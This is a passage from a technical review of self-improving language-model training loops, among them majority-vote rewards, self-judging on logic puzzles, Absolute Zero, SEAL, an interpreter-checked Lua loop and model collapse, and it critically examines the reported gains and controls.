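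Zuo and colleagues compared their method with reinforcement learning that used the true answers to the MATH-500 questions, which they call the leakage setting. The two learning curves nearly coincided, which is good evidence that votes can stand in for an answer key on questions of this difficulty. The comparison doesn't show whether the gains extend to new questions, because the run with true answers was also trained on the test questions. In another experiment, they trained the 7-billion-parameter model on one benchmark and tested it on the others. They report substantial improvements there too, so the gains don't come only from fitting particular questions.

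They also report that the trained model's single answers beat the base model's majority vote on every benchmark by a considerable margin. Shafayat and colleagues, who tried the same idea with the same base model, compared the majority votes of the trained and base models and described the gains as noticeable but relatively limited. The reason for the difference between the two groups is unclear. Prompts and the method of extracting final answers could both matter, particularly for a base model that does not always present its answers in the expected form.

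The method works on AIME even though the votes were right on only 37% of the questions at the start of training. Zuo and colleagues explain this with what they call a lucky hit, where an answer gets the correct reward despite a wrong label. Suppose the true answer is 72 and the vote picks 24. An answer of 144 earns 0, just as it would with the correct label. Only answers of 24 and 72 receive the wrong reward. When a model's mistakes are widely scattered, most of its answers match neither the true answer nor the vote, and by this count 92% of the initial rewards were correct.

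That percentage makes the training signal look better than it is. The vote was initially wrong on 63% of the questions, and on those questions every answer that earned a reward of 1 was wrong. Other wrong answers correctly received a reward of 0, which helps somewhat by making them less likely. But the training also promotes the wrong answer that won the vote and discourages the right one whenever it appears.

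Zuo and colleagues then divided MATH-500 into its five levels of difficulty and trained a smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on each separately. It gained 45.4 points on the easiest level and only 16.8 on the hardest, and they attribute the smaller gain to a lack of prior knowledge. But before training, the model solved only 25.9% of the easiest problems, compared with 36.3% of those in the middle level, so it was probably having trouble with something besides mathematics, such as finishing an answer and stopping. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens before training, with a limit of 3,072, and 624 afterward. Some of the gain on the easiest level may therefore have come from fixing a problem unrelated to mathematics.

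### Letting the model judge its own answers

Voting requires short final answers that a program can count. A model can also read a complete solution and judge whether it is correct, which in principle works for any kind of answer. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model can improve using only questions and its own judgement, compared with the same training on true labels.

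Rashtchian, Qi and colleagues used Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Their conference slides of the same title include an example with two people. Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight. Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. If Zoey were a knight, Oliver would be a knave, but his statement would then be true, which is impossible for a knave. So Zoey is a knave and Oliver is a knight.

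These puzzles suit the purpose well because each has exactly one solution, a program can generate them, and their difficulty rises with the number of people. Two people allow 4 combinations of knights and knaves, and eight allow 256. The researchers trained the models on puzzles with two or three people and tested them on 800 puzzles with between two and eight. An answer counted only if it identified everyone correctly.

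The main experiments used Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with about 4 billion parameters. In each round, it wrote eight solutions to every puzzle and judged each solution 16 times. The researchers labeled a solution good if at least a set share of its verdicts, usually 60%, were "correct", and bad if at least that share were "incorrect". They discarded the rest and used preference training on pairs of good and bad solutions.

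| Training of Gemma 3 4B | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people | All puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 31.0% | 10.3% | 31.0% |
| One self-judged round | 70.9% | 45.4% | 17.5% | 40.7% |
| Two self-judged rounds | 74.2% | 46.9% | 20.3% | 43.3% |
| Three self-judged rounds | 75.2% | 49.6% | 19.7% | 44.1% |
| One round with true labels | 78.4% | 52.6% | 21.4% | 46.6% |
| One self-judged round, then one with true labels | 82.4% | 58.6% | 30.2% | 53.2% |
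| Self-judged on 2–3 people, then on 4–5 | 76.2% | 49.7% | 20.6% | 44.8% |
| True labels on 2–3 people, then on 4–5 | 84.2% | 60.2% | 28.2% | 53.3% |

Three self-judged rounds raised accuracy from 31.0% to 44.1%, and the improvement extended to puzzles larger than any in training. Qi and colleagues compare the self-judged results with 53.3% for true labels, but that figure is not quite comparable with 44.1% because it comes from runs that also trained on puzzles with four or five people. Fairer comparisons give similar gaps. With both sizes of puzzle in training, self-judging reached 44.8%, 8.5 points below the result with true labels. On the small puzzles alone, a second round raised accuracy to 43.3% with the model's own labels and to 53.2% with true ones.

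True labels had their largest relative advantage on the hardest puzzles. The second round with true labels raised accuracy on puzzles with six to eight people from 17.5% to 30.2%, while two further self-judged rounds left it at about 20%. The small training puzzles could therefore teach the model more about the large ones than it learned from its own labels.

The gain from the third round is also less certain than it looks, because it depends on the required share of verdicts. The researchers tried four settings for this share and reported the best, which gave 44.1% in the third round. The other three gave between 40.4% and 42.6%, all lower than the score after two rounds.

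Meanwhile, pass@32 barely changed, from 78.0% for the base model to 77.4%, 78.2% and 78.8% after the first, second and third rounds. Qi and colleagues interpret this as a sign of sharpening.

### Why the size of the model matters

The same procedure barely helped the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma. Its accuracy rose from 7.8% to 8.4% at the best setting and fell at the other three. Training on true labels raised it to 12.5%, so the model could learn from these puzzles, but its own labels were too poor to help much.

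Qi and colleagues tested the judges on 50 correct and 50 incorrect solutions. The 4-billion-parameter model accepted 26 of the correct ones and 21 of the incorrect ones, an overall accuracy of 55%. This is little better than chance, but the arithmetic of preference training helps explain why it can be enough. If a pair contains one correct and one incorrect solution, and the verdicts are independent, the judge has a 0.52 × 0.58, or 0.30, chance of accepting only the correct solution and a 0.42 × 0.48, or 0.20, chance of accepting only the incorrect one. So in about 60% of the pairs where the judge accepts only one solution, the model is trained to prefer the correct one, and over thousands of pairs the errors partly cancel. For the 1-billion-parameter judge, which accepted 16 correct and 15 incorrect solutions, the same calculation gives 52%.

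After one round, the larger of these two models also judged solutions better. It accepted 31 correct solutions and 9 incorrect ones, so by the same calculation 88% of usable pairs were in the right order. Yet the next self-judged round added 2.6 points, compared with 12.5 from true labels. The remaining errors may do more harm because they are systematic. A model that uses a fallacy when it writes a solution is likely to accept the same fallacy when it judges one.

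The researchers also let the model criticise and rewrite its solutions over several turns, and formed a training pair whenever the judge rejected one version and accepted the next. This raised the 4-billion-parameter model to 42.2% in a single round, slightly better than judging without revision. In a sample of 100 solutions, revising each solution once corrected 27 wrong answers but made 12 right ones wrong. For the smallest model, these two numbers were close, and revision brought no overall gain.

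The results for Gemma 3 12B were quite different. Its score rose from 47.5% to 51.1% with plain judging, 52.8% with revision and 53.6% with true labels. On the hardest puzzles, it scored slightly higher with revision than with true labels (27.5% against 27.0%). This is the study's best result for self-labelling, and it suggests that the gap between self-labelling and true labels may close as models improve. However, the comparison covers one round on one kind of puzzle, and even true labels raised the score by only about six points. Size is also not the only factor. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from another family, rose from 17.3% to 19.4% with its own labels and to 30.6% with true ones.

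### Weaker results on broader questions

Qi and colleagues then replaced the puzzles with OpenThoughts3, a public collection of reasoning questions that includes proofs and science problems no simple program can check. They trained on 20,000 samples and tested on other benchmarks, including MATHHard, the hardest problems from MATH, and TabMWP, a set of word problems about tables.

| Test | Gemma 3 4B before | After | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before | After |
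|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 89.2% | 89.0% | 90.2% | 90.6% |
| MATH500 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 73.5% | 76.0% |
| MATHHard | 53.7% | 55.1% | 49.7% | 51.5% |
| TabMWP | 84.5% | 87.4% | 91.9% | 92.3% |
| Knights and Knaves | 31.0% | 33.2% | 18.1% | 17.6% |

Most of these changes are small improvements. Doubling the data to 40,000 samples brought little further benefit, and the scores on TabMWP and the puzzles fell slightly. The researchers suspect that the model cannot reliably tell a plausible but flawed solution from a sound one when the questions are open-ended. They could not test this directly because they had no answer key for training a comparison model.

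There was also less to gain on MATH500, where Gemma 3 4B already had a pass@1 of 75.8% and a pass@32 of 93.8%. That is a gap of 18 points, compared with 47 points on the puzzles. If the loop mainly makes the model more reliable on problems it can already sometimes solve, gains should be smaller on MATH500. But this explains only part of the contrast, because one round closed about a fifth of the gap on the puzzles and less than a tenth of the gap on MATH500.

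### When the model writes the problems too

All of these loops start with questions from an outside source. Absolute Zero, which Zhao, Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025, has the model write its own questions, as On-Policy Self-Training does, but uses a program to check the answers. The model proposes reasoning tasks based on code and then tries to solve them. A task might be to work out what a program that doubles a number and adds 3 outputs when the input is 5. A code executor checks that the proposed task is valid, runs the program and compares the model's answer with the true output, 13.

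The model writes both the problems and the solutions, but the executor determines which solutions are correct. Even if the model predicts an output of 16 with high confidence, the executor returns 13. This avoids the main weakness of voting. However, the tasks must be ones a computer can run, and the executor does not measure whether practising them teaches the model anything useful. The mathematics tests are therefore important because they measure transfer from the coding tasks to a different subject.

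Qi and colleagues compared the released models with others of the same size. One version, which started from the general Qwen2.5-7B base model, had scored 74.4% on MATH500 in its developers' own report. Qi and colleagues measured about the same score, 73.5%, for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which the Qwen team had trained to follow instructions. On the other tests, the first version was well behind Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 84.0% against 90.2% on GSM8K, 32.8% against 49.7% on MATHHard, and 5.1% against 18.1% on Knights and Knaves. A second version, which started from a coding model, did better on MATHHard (40.1%) but still trailed.

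These comparisons do not show how much the loop achieved because, as Qi and colleagues acknowledge, Absolute Zero and the instruction-trained model had different starting points and training. The relevant baseline is the base model before this training, Qwen2.5-7B, which Zuo and colleagues measured at 60.5% on MATH-500, about 14 points below Absolute Zero. The two scores come from different test set-ups, so the difference only roughly indicates that the coding tasks helped with mathematics.

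R-Zero, presented by Huang, Yu and colleagues the same year, uses no executor. One copy of the model, the challenger, earns rewards for writing problems at the edge of what another copy, the solver, can do. The solver trains on these problems, using the majority vote among its own answers as the label for each. Over successive rounds, the problems get harder and a smaller share of the labels is correct.

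This decline follows from the design. Problems at the edge of the solver's ability are those on which its answers disagree, and votes are least reliable on such problems. In the earlier example with two plausible answers, if the solver is right half the time, so is the vote, however many answers it draws. The challenger also cannot reliably tell a hard problem from a badly posed one, since both split the vote. Choosing easier problems would improve the labels, as it did for Shafayat and colleagues, but the solver would learn less from them. An outside check largely removes this conflict, because a known answer remains correct however hard the problem is.

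### SEAL: a model that writes its own training notes

In the remaining variant, the model writes material for its own further training, rather than answers or problems. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) call this material a self-edit and their system SEAL. In the inner loop, the model reads something new and writes a self-edit, and a copy of the model trains on it. The outer loop tests the copy on questions with known answers and rewards the self-edits that led to better results. The researchers used ReST-EM for this after finding other reinforcement learning methods unstable. The known answers give SEAL an outside check, but the check takes a lot of computation, because testing a single self-edit requires 30 to 45 seconds of training and evaluation.

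In one experiment, the new material was a short passage from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. Qwen2.5-7B wrote notes on the passage as a list of implications, trained on the passage and the notes, then answered questions without seeing the passage. The outer loop ran for two rounds, each using 50 passages with five sets of notes per passage. The researchers evaluated the result on single passages and after training on 200 passages at once, with 974 questions in total.

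| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's notes, before the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and the model's notes, after the outer loop | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Almost half of the experiment's usually cited gain, from 33.5% to 47.0%, came from adding notes of any kind. The outer loop, which is the new part, contributed 7.3 points on single passages and 2.8 points on 200 passages. The 200-passage figure is probably more useful, since nobody would keep a separately trained model for each passage. The model's notes also beat those of GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model, though by only 0.7 points on single passages.

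Over the rounds the notes became more detailed. Zweiger and colleagues found that asking for longer notes also helped, and that the outer loop then added a similar gain on top, so length explained only part of the improvement. The score measures how many facts from a passage the model can recall. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), which re-ran the single-passage test, notes that each self-edit puts information into the model and does not test whether the model has become better at absorbing information. When the researchers gave the model one passage after another and kept every update, its performance on the earlier passages gradually declined.

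The other experiment produced SEAL's highest score, 72.5%, on tasks from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). In each ARC task, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, and must work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other and apply it to a new grid. The model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, produced self-edits that were choices from a fixed set of options, with no reasoning about the grids. The options included whether to add rotated or reflected copies of the examples, how fast to train and for how long.

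Zweiger and colleagues used 11 tasks for training and 8 for evaluation. Most ARC tasks are too hard for a model this small, so they kept only tasks that the same base model could solve after training with the best settings people had found. Those settings score 100% in their results because of this selection. The 72.5% measures how often the model picked settings that worked on tasks already known to be solvable, not how much of ARC it could solve.

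The sample is also very small. With five self-edits for each of 8 tasks, 72.5% means 29 successes in 40 attempts, compared with 8 in 40 before the outer loop. Chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large improvement, even though attempts at the same task are not independent. But the model may have learned something quite simple. The human-designed settings were the same for every task, and Zweiger and colleagues describe the goal as learning a fixed self-edit, which is why they considered so few training tasks sufficient. The Decoder's *Researchers say they may have found a ladder* reported the rise from 20% to 72.5% on "a reasoning task" but did not mention that the tasks had been selected, so a reader could easily mistake the figure for a score on ARC.

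## Whether repeated rounds add anything to the first

Many of these loops gained most in their first round. The small model that Costello and colleagues trained made two-thirds of its progress in that round, and the one that Qi and colleagues trained on puzzles made about three-quarters. If one larger round would have done as well, repeating the process takes more work for little benefit.

A score that climbs from round to round can support three claims, which need different evidence:

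- Scores rise over the rounds. Researchers have to test every round's model on the same held-out questions, preferably ones that also played no part in the design of the loop. They also have to repeat the whole loop with different random seeds, because a single run can climb by luck.
- The rounds beat one training run on as much data. A matched-data control tests this by training the base model once on as much comparable data as the loop gathered over all its rounds.
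- Each round makes the next more productive. This would require the gain per new example, or per unit of computing, to grow over the rounds. At the least, a trained model should write better training data than the base model does.

The evidence for repetition so far is thin. In ReST-EM, for example, later rounds added little, and Singh and colleagues suspected overfitting.

### Learning Lua from an interpreter

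Schröder (2026), in *The Frontier Must Grow*, addressed all three claims with one experiment. This is a single-author preprint from the company Swedish Embedded, dated November 2026, and it is unusually open about what failed. The task is to predict what a short program prints. The programs are in Lua, a scripting language, and an interpreter supplies the true output. The model is Qwen3-4B, an open model with about 4 billion parameters, which had to answer directly without writing out its reasoning. A round goes like this:

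1. The current model writes programs about sections of the Lua manual, and the interpreter runs them.
2. The model predicts the output of each program four times. If at least one prediction is wrong, the program joins a pool of training data.
3. Schröder trains the base model afresh on the whole pool, with the interpreter's outputs as the correct answers. The resulting model writes the next round's programs.

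Only the pool of programs carries over from one round to the next, and it grew from 300 to 900 and then 2,100. Schröder ran four lineages (independent copies of the whole loop with different seeds) for three rounds each.

Most of the loops described earlier train a model on its own correct answers. This one uses the interpreter's answers to problems the model got wrong, including problems it never gets right, so every round adds new correct information. A program that the model predicts correctly with probability p enters the pool with probability 1 − p⁴, which is 94% for p = 0.5, 34% for p = 0.9 and 4% for p = 0.99. Hard programs are therefore more likely to enter the pool, whether or not the model can learn from them.

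### The same models on three tests

The size of the improvement depends heavily on the test.

| Test | Base model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The loop's own development sets, 400 programs per lineage | 40–55% | – | – | 65–73% |
| Reused exam, 889 programs | 1.3% | 13.0% | 19.0% | 24.6% |
| Fresh exam, 2,340 programs | 8.3% | 8.7% | 13.8% | 16.7% |

The exam scores are averages over the four lineages.

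Scores on the development sets rose by 18 to 27 points. These sets contain no training programs, but the base model wrote three-quarters of their programs, in much the same way as it wrote the training data, so they measure performance on very similar material. The loop also used these scores to decide whether to accept each new model, although it accepted any model with a net gain and never rejected one.

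The reused exam consists of programs that code generated from 25 templates. Schröder kept only those that the base model had failed in four attempts. Before the run, Schröder registered that it would count as a success if at least three of the four lineages improved in all three rounds. A round counted as an improvement if the new model gained significantly more programs than it lost relative to its predecessor. All four lineages improved in every round, and the weakest step gained 67 programs and lost 36.

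But programs from the same template are not independent. When Schröder allowed for this, the third round was a clear improvement in only one or two lineages, depending on the type of interval. Schröder had also used the exam in three earlier series and chosen each new design after seeing the results. A procedure can become fitted to an exam this way even if no model trains on the exam.

After the loop finished, Schröder drew a fresh exam from 78 templates, without selecting for the base model's failures. The score on this exam rose from 8.3% to 16.7%. The first round added 0.4 points (95% interval −1.6 to 2.3), the second 5.0 (2.6 to 7.9) and the third 2.9 (1.1 to 5.0). The experiment did not meet the registered criteria for the fresh exam, which required the first round to help as well.

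The first round looked so good on the reused exam partly because of how Schröder had selected the programs. On the fresh exam, the first-round models gained 3.8% of the programs that the base model had missed and lost 37.1% of those it had answered correctly. The net change is

0.917 × 3.8 − 0.083 × 37.1 ≈ 0.4 points.

An exam made up of problems the base model failed can show gains but almost no losses. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the reused and fresh exams, because after the first round the model got about 12% of the previously missed programs right on the reused exam, compared with 3.8% on the fresh one. The rest may be due to the narrower range of templates or the repeated use of the exam to choose designs.

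The programs that models got right also changed from round to round. In the third round, models failed between 14% and 30% of the reused-exam programs that their predecessors had got right, despite training on all of the same data and more. To measure how much of this was chance, Schröder retrained the final models on identical data with new seeds. Average accuracy on the fresh exam only changed from 16.7% to 16.9%, but many individual answers changed. In one pair, one model got 87 programs right that the other missed, and missed 57 that the other got right. This difference would have passed the registered test for improvement, although only the seed had changed. The lineages' perfect record on the reused exam is therefore weak evidence for the procedure, much weaker than the averages on the fresh exam.

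The fresh exam still includes the old templates, and many of its programs resemble training programs, though none match exactly. Schröder ran both the training and the exam, and has not released the exam for others to check. The gain also applies only to answering without written reasoning. With written reasoning switched on, the untrained model answered at least 47.3% of the exam.

### One training run on as much data

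In the matched-data control, the base model wrote and selected 2,100 programs by the same rule, and Schröder trained it on them once, in four new lineages. These models scored 14.6% on the fresh exam, compared with 16.7% after three rounds. The difference is 2.1 points, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 4.6, so the result is inconclusive. The loop may have a small advantage, but training once on the same amount of data produced three-quarters of the loop's gain.

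The loop also used more computing than the control. Its final models trained for 525 steps, as the control did, but the earlier rounds took another 300 steps, and the intermediate models also had to write and predict programs. A fairer comparison would use the same amount of extra computing to improve the control, for example by searching for better programs.

More data helped with or without repeated rounds. As the number of programs rose from 900 to 2,100, the loop improved from 13.8% to 16.7% and the single-run control from 12.4% to 14.6%. This fits the explanation that most of the improvement came from the growing pool of correct answers.

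There is no sign that the rounds became steadily more productive. For every 100 new programs, the three rounds added about 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2 points. Suitable programs also became harder to find. In the first round, the model made at least one error on 84% to 93% of the programs for which it made predictions, but by the third it did so on only 47% to 54%. This is partly because the model was predicting better, but it means that a later round has to generate more programs for each one it can use.

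Schröder also compared sources of training tasks in an exploratory experiment with no registered criterion. A 4-billion-parameter model learned Lua from tasks written by its own latest version, by the untrained base model or by a 27-billion-parameter model. With six to nine runs per source, the average gains were 10.9, 10.9 and 11.2 correct answers on a 46-question test. This suggests that better models don't write much better tasks, but the experiment could easily have missed a difference of two answers. Short programs with outputs fixed by an interpreter also leave little room for a more skilful writer to improve the tasks.

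### What went wrong in the earlier series

The experiment described so far is S4, the last of four series. In the first, S1, early versions of the loop raised scores on test questions from the loop. When Schröder regraded the models using a neutral request, he found that most of the gain was adaptation to the format of the loop's questions. This finding led to the 889-program exam.

Later versions in S1 trained on the interpreter's outputs and did better. Three runs started with no correct programs on the exam and reached 67, 83 and 59 after three rounds. They met a criterion that pooled the runs, but pooling can hide differences in when each run improved. When Schröder repeated the procedure and required individual lineages to improve three times in a row, only one of four did.

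S2 replaced the interpreter's answers with reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. After one round, each of the four lineages had gained two to four exam programs. The gains were probably limited because the model could learn only from programs it sometimes got right, whereas it can learn from the interpreter's answer even when every attempt fails.

S3 again trained on the interpreter's answers, but each round continued from the previous round's model instead of starting from the base. All four lineages improved in the first two rounds. In the third, one stayed level and one got worse. By then the models mispredicted only 860 of their 1,942 programs, down from 2,127 of 2,400 in the first round, so a growing share of their training data was programs they already predicted correctly.

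For S4, Schröder restarted from the base model each round, enlarged the pool and changed how programs entered it. Because these changes were made at once, the results do not show which mattered.

The loop also failed to show a gain with a 27-billion-parameter model that learned from its own attempts at software and engineering tasks. The loop accepted the new model as an improvement in both rounds, but the software serving the model had cut off some of the base model's original test attempts. When Schröder retested the base model under the newer conditions, neither round showed a gain over it. The base model already solved about nine in ten of the test tasks, so there was little room for improvement.

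### Repeated training without a correctness filter

If nothing checks the generated data, repeated training can lose information that was in the original text, a decline generally called model collapse. The best-known study of this problem is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). According to the summary in *Technohybridism* (2026), it found that indiscriminate training on generated data causes the tails of the original distribution, its rare content, to disappear.

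Suppose a word occurs once in a text of a million words, and a model learns its frequency perfectly. If the model then writes a million words at random, it has about a 37% chance of leaving the word out. If it does, a new model trained only on that text will never produce the word, and neither will its successors. A word that originally occurred ten times has less than a 0.01% chance of disappearing in one round, but its frequency will drift and may eventually reach zero. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) showed that the number of rounds before a word disappears is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text.

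The usual remedy for model collapse is to keep some human-written data in the training set, as *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) explains. *Technohybridism* cites a 2024 finding by Gerstgrasser and colleagues that collapse can be avoided if generated data are added to real data instead of replacing them. Collapse is therefore mainly a risk for loops that repeatedly discard the original data and do not check the new data.

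Much of the early evidence came from small models. Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, looked for the same effect in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, a family of open models. In each of three rounds, the current model generated a billion tokens of ordinary text and was then trained further on that text. It generated each text either without a prompt or from a short extract of its original training data.

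The average score on six benchmarks fell slightly in every round, for both models and all three lengths of extract. Without an extract, the smaller model fell from 59.9% to 58.6% after three rounds and the larger one from 65.3% to 63.6%. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, also got worse, except in the larger model's first round without an extract. In that round, its perplexity on the original training data improved from 9.61 to 9.32, but it worsened to 10.24 by the third.

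Nakamura and colleagues also tried keeping only texts with low, medium or high perplexity. None of these filters raised the smaller model's average above its starting score. As a control, they trained both models on a billion tokens from a real training corpus. The smaller model improved to 60.6% and the larger one stayed at 65.3%, so the training process was not causing the decline. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that successful self-improvement depends on outside intelligence that people build into the process. That is plausible, but they tested only simple text generation and filtering by perplexity, not a loop that checks for correct answers.

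A single round of unfiltered training can also help. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated about 5 million tokens of text from Qwen2.5-0.5B with no prompt, then trained the model on that text with very small parameter updates. The model improved on reasoning, mathematics and code. Training on the same amount of ordinary multilingual text did not produce these gains. Before training, the researchers removed passages that shared eight consecutive tokens with the benchmarks' test questions. Generated texts with little similarity to GSM8K's questions improved GSM8K scores as much as more similar texts did, which makes leaked questions a less likely explanation.

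Under the same procedure, however, Llama-3.2-1B improved slightly on some multiple-choice tests, made no progress in mathematics and got much worse at code. Qwen2.5-0.5B learned most from its own text, less from that of a larger model in the same series, and least from Llama's. Alemohammad and colleagues think the training brings out abilities the model already has. They hypothesize that this works only if the text is compatible with the model, but they did not measure compatibility directly.

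The paper calls the gains transient, but the model wrote its text only once and then trained on it 40 times, so the term describes changes within a single round. With the most varied text, its GSM8K score rose quickly and then fell back towards the starting level, while its gains on two multiple-choice tests lasted. The experiment shows that some models can improve by training on their own unfiltered text, but not whether a second batch from the improved model would help further.

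Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, ran repeated rounds of training but measured personality traits and beliefs rather than accuracy. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. They gave models one of seven traits, such as superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity, then trained each new version on the previous version's output. Another model scored the strength of the trait and the coherence of the text.

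When each round applied ordinary fine-tuning to the initial model, traits usually faded or stayed at about the same strength. In the experiments with free-form documents, only 12 of 270 runs amplified a trait, which the researchers defined as a rise of at least 15 points out of 100 by the fourth round or later. Amplification was also sensitive to small changes. One model became more superstitious from round to round after learning the trait from 24 examples, but the trait almost vanished when the researchers used 26. When a trait was amplified, the text usually became less coherent, and one model ended up writing almost nothing but lucky emojis.

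With preference training, however, traits often grew stronger when each round continued from the latest model. Roe and colleagues trained the model to prefer its predecessor's answers to the initial model's, which pushed it in the same direction each round. When they restarted from the initial model, the traits mostly stopped growing. The accuracy loops also differ in where they restart, so this result is a reason for caution about continuing from the latest model. The experiment doesn't directly show whether repeated rounds improve reasoning, though, because a stronger trait doesn't imply a better answer.

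### How much curation the theory requires

Curation here means any outside information about which answers are good. Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025) proved in *Escaping Collapse* that a loop can reach near-perfect accuracy on its training problems even when most of the answers it gets from outside are wrong.

In each round of their procedure, the model writes k answers to every problem, and a perfect checker keeps a correct one if there is any. An outside source then answers the problems the model missed. At least a fraction β of its answers must be correct, but nobody needs to know which. The next model trains on all the data so far. If α is the total weight of each round's outside answers, where one kept model answer has weight 1, then the final model's error rate is at most ε after

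T ≥ log(2/ε)/β + 2α/(βε) + 1

rounds, provided that k ≥ (2 log T + log N)/β, where N is the number of problems. The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − 1/T.

Suppose there are 7,000 problems, only 10% of the outside answers are correct, and both the target error ε and the weight α are 0.05. The formula gives 58 rounds with 170 answers per problem in each, which is enough to guarantee the result, though fewer may suffice. The proof works because each round gives some of the remaining problems a correct answer. Once a problem has one, the model can produce the answer itself, the checker keeps it, and correct copies accumulate in the training data until they outweigh earlier mistakes.

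Amin and colleagues call the required curation nearly minimal, which is true of the outside answers but not of the whole procedure. The checker must judge every model answer correctly, and the outside source must still answer at least a fraction β of the problems correctly when only the hardest are left. The proof also assumes that each new model exactly reproduces the answer frequencies in its training data. It covers only the training problems, so it gives no guarantee for new ones.

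The researchers ran simplified versions of the procedure on Gemma 2 2B for five rounds each. They tested the models on GSM8K and on MBPP, a set of basic Python programming problems.

| Training | GSM8K test | MBPP test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9% | 27.4% |
| One round on human-written solutions | 36.9% | 25.8% |
| Five rounds, no filter | 15.3% | 19.4% |
| Five rounds, correct answers only | 37.1% | 32.0% |
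| Five rounds, correct answers plus extra answers to missed problems | 44.6% | 32.8% |

Without a filter, accuracy fell on both tests. Costello and colleagues found that one unfiltered round raised the score of a Gemma model of the same size, so the damage may build up over rounds, although the two groups trained and tested their models differently.

The untrained Gemma, not people or a stronger model, produced the extra answers in the last row. In each GSM8K round, it made all 56,000 of its attempts on problems that the current model had missed. If any attempts at a problem were correct, the researchers added all the correct ones; otherwise, they added a wrong one. Targeting missed problems helped on GSM8K, where adding answers to randomly chosen problems gave 42.0%, but not on MBPP, where random selection did slightly better.

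The results clearly show that the filter matters. They provide much less evidence about whether repetition helps, because the researchers did not train the base model once on all the correct answers that five rounds produced.

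## New ability, or old ability made more reliable

Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems. On each try, the base model has a 0.375 chance of solving each of 80 problems and no chance of solving the other 20, so its pass@1 is 30%. The chance of failing 16 times in a row on one of the 80 is 0.625^16, about 0.05%, so with 16 tries the model will almost certainly solve each of them, and its pass@16 is about 80%. After training, the model solves 75 of the problems every time and the other 25 never, so its pass@1 and pass@16 are both 75%.

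The trained model scores 45 points higher than the base model on single answers but can solve five fewer problems. The base model overtakes it on the sixth try, when the base model's score rises from 72.4% to 75.2%. Training therefore looks like a large gain in ability at pass@1 but a small loss at pass@16.

The totals also don't show which problems changed. The 75 solved problems might all be among the original 80, or they might include three that the base model never solved, in which case training added three problems and lost eight. *MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, 2025) calls the added share expansion and the lost share shrinkage. Both shares depend on how many tries each model gets.

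### Sharpening

A model that trains on its own output without outside feedback receives no new information, so it is not obvious why it should improve. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) propose that the model can already produce good responses but often fails to in ordinary generation, and that training helps it produce them more reliably.

A model can fail to produce its own most likely response. Suppose it starts with token A 60% of the time and token B 40% of the time. After A, three continuations are equally likely, so each complete response has probability 0.2. After B there is only one continuation, so that response has probability 0.4. A program that picks the most likely token at each step will choose A, although the most likely complete response starts with B. For long responses, finding the most likely one can be computationally intractable,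 while computing the probability of a given response is easy.

Huang and colleagues define a self-reward that measures the model's confidence in a response. In their theorems, it is log base(y | x), the log of the probability that the base model gives response y to question x. The response with the highest self-reward is written y*(x). A trained model is (ε, δ)-sharpened if it gives y*(x) with probability at least 1 − δ on at least a share 1 − ε of the questions. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, it gives the base model's most probable response at least 80% of the time on at least 90% of the questions.

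This definition does not require the favourite response to be correct. When that response is wrong, sharpening reinforces the error, just as training on a mistaken majority vote does.

The theory also predicts how much sampling this takes. Let C be the average over questions of 1 / base(y*(x) | x), so that C is 50 if the base model gives its most likely response one time in 50 on every question. One method draws N responses per question, keeps the most likely one and fine-tunes on it. Huang and colleagues prove that this works with N on the order of C/ε, and that in the worst case any method that learns only from such samples and their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows with C. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores can avoid this dependence on C for some classes of model, but its target is still the base model's most likely response.

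On every dataset in their experiments, choosing the likeliest of 50 responses beat token-by-token choice for at least one model. It sometimes made results worse, for example by selecting short responses that left out the reasoning. Fine-tuning Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, on its likeliest responses raised its accuracy by 19% in relative terms on MATH, but by less than 2% on GSM8K. The researchers trained only the combinations of model and task that had looked most promising, and reported the best point in each run, so the results show that sharpening can work but not how often it does.

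With an outside check, the filter selects correct responses instead of confident ones, but it can still keep only what the model has produced. In the 100-problem example, a perfect filter would keep correct answers to 80 problems and none to the other 20. A model that reproduced this selection exactly would score 80% with a single answer, the same as the base model with many tries. If loops only sharpen, the base model's pass@k at large k is a ceiling on the trained model's pass@1.

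### The generation-verification gap

When the model filters its own answers, it may fall well short of that ceiling. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much a filter could help before any training takes place. Let J(f) be the accuracy of a model f, and let f[g] be the distribution that remains after a judge g has filtered f's responses to each question. The generation-verification gap is

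gap(f, g) = J(f[g]) − J(f).

In a loop without outside help, f and g are the same model. The relative gap is the improvement on each question divided by the room for improvement (1 minus the original accuracy), averaged over all questions.

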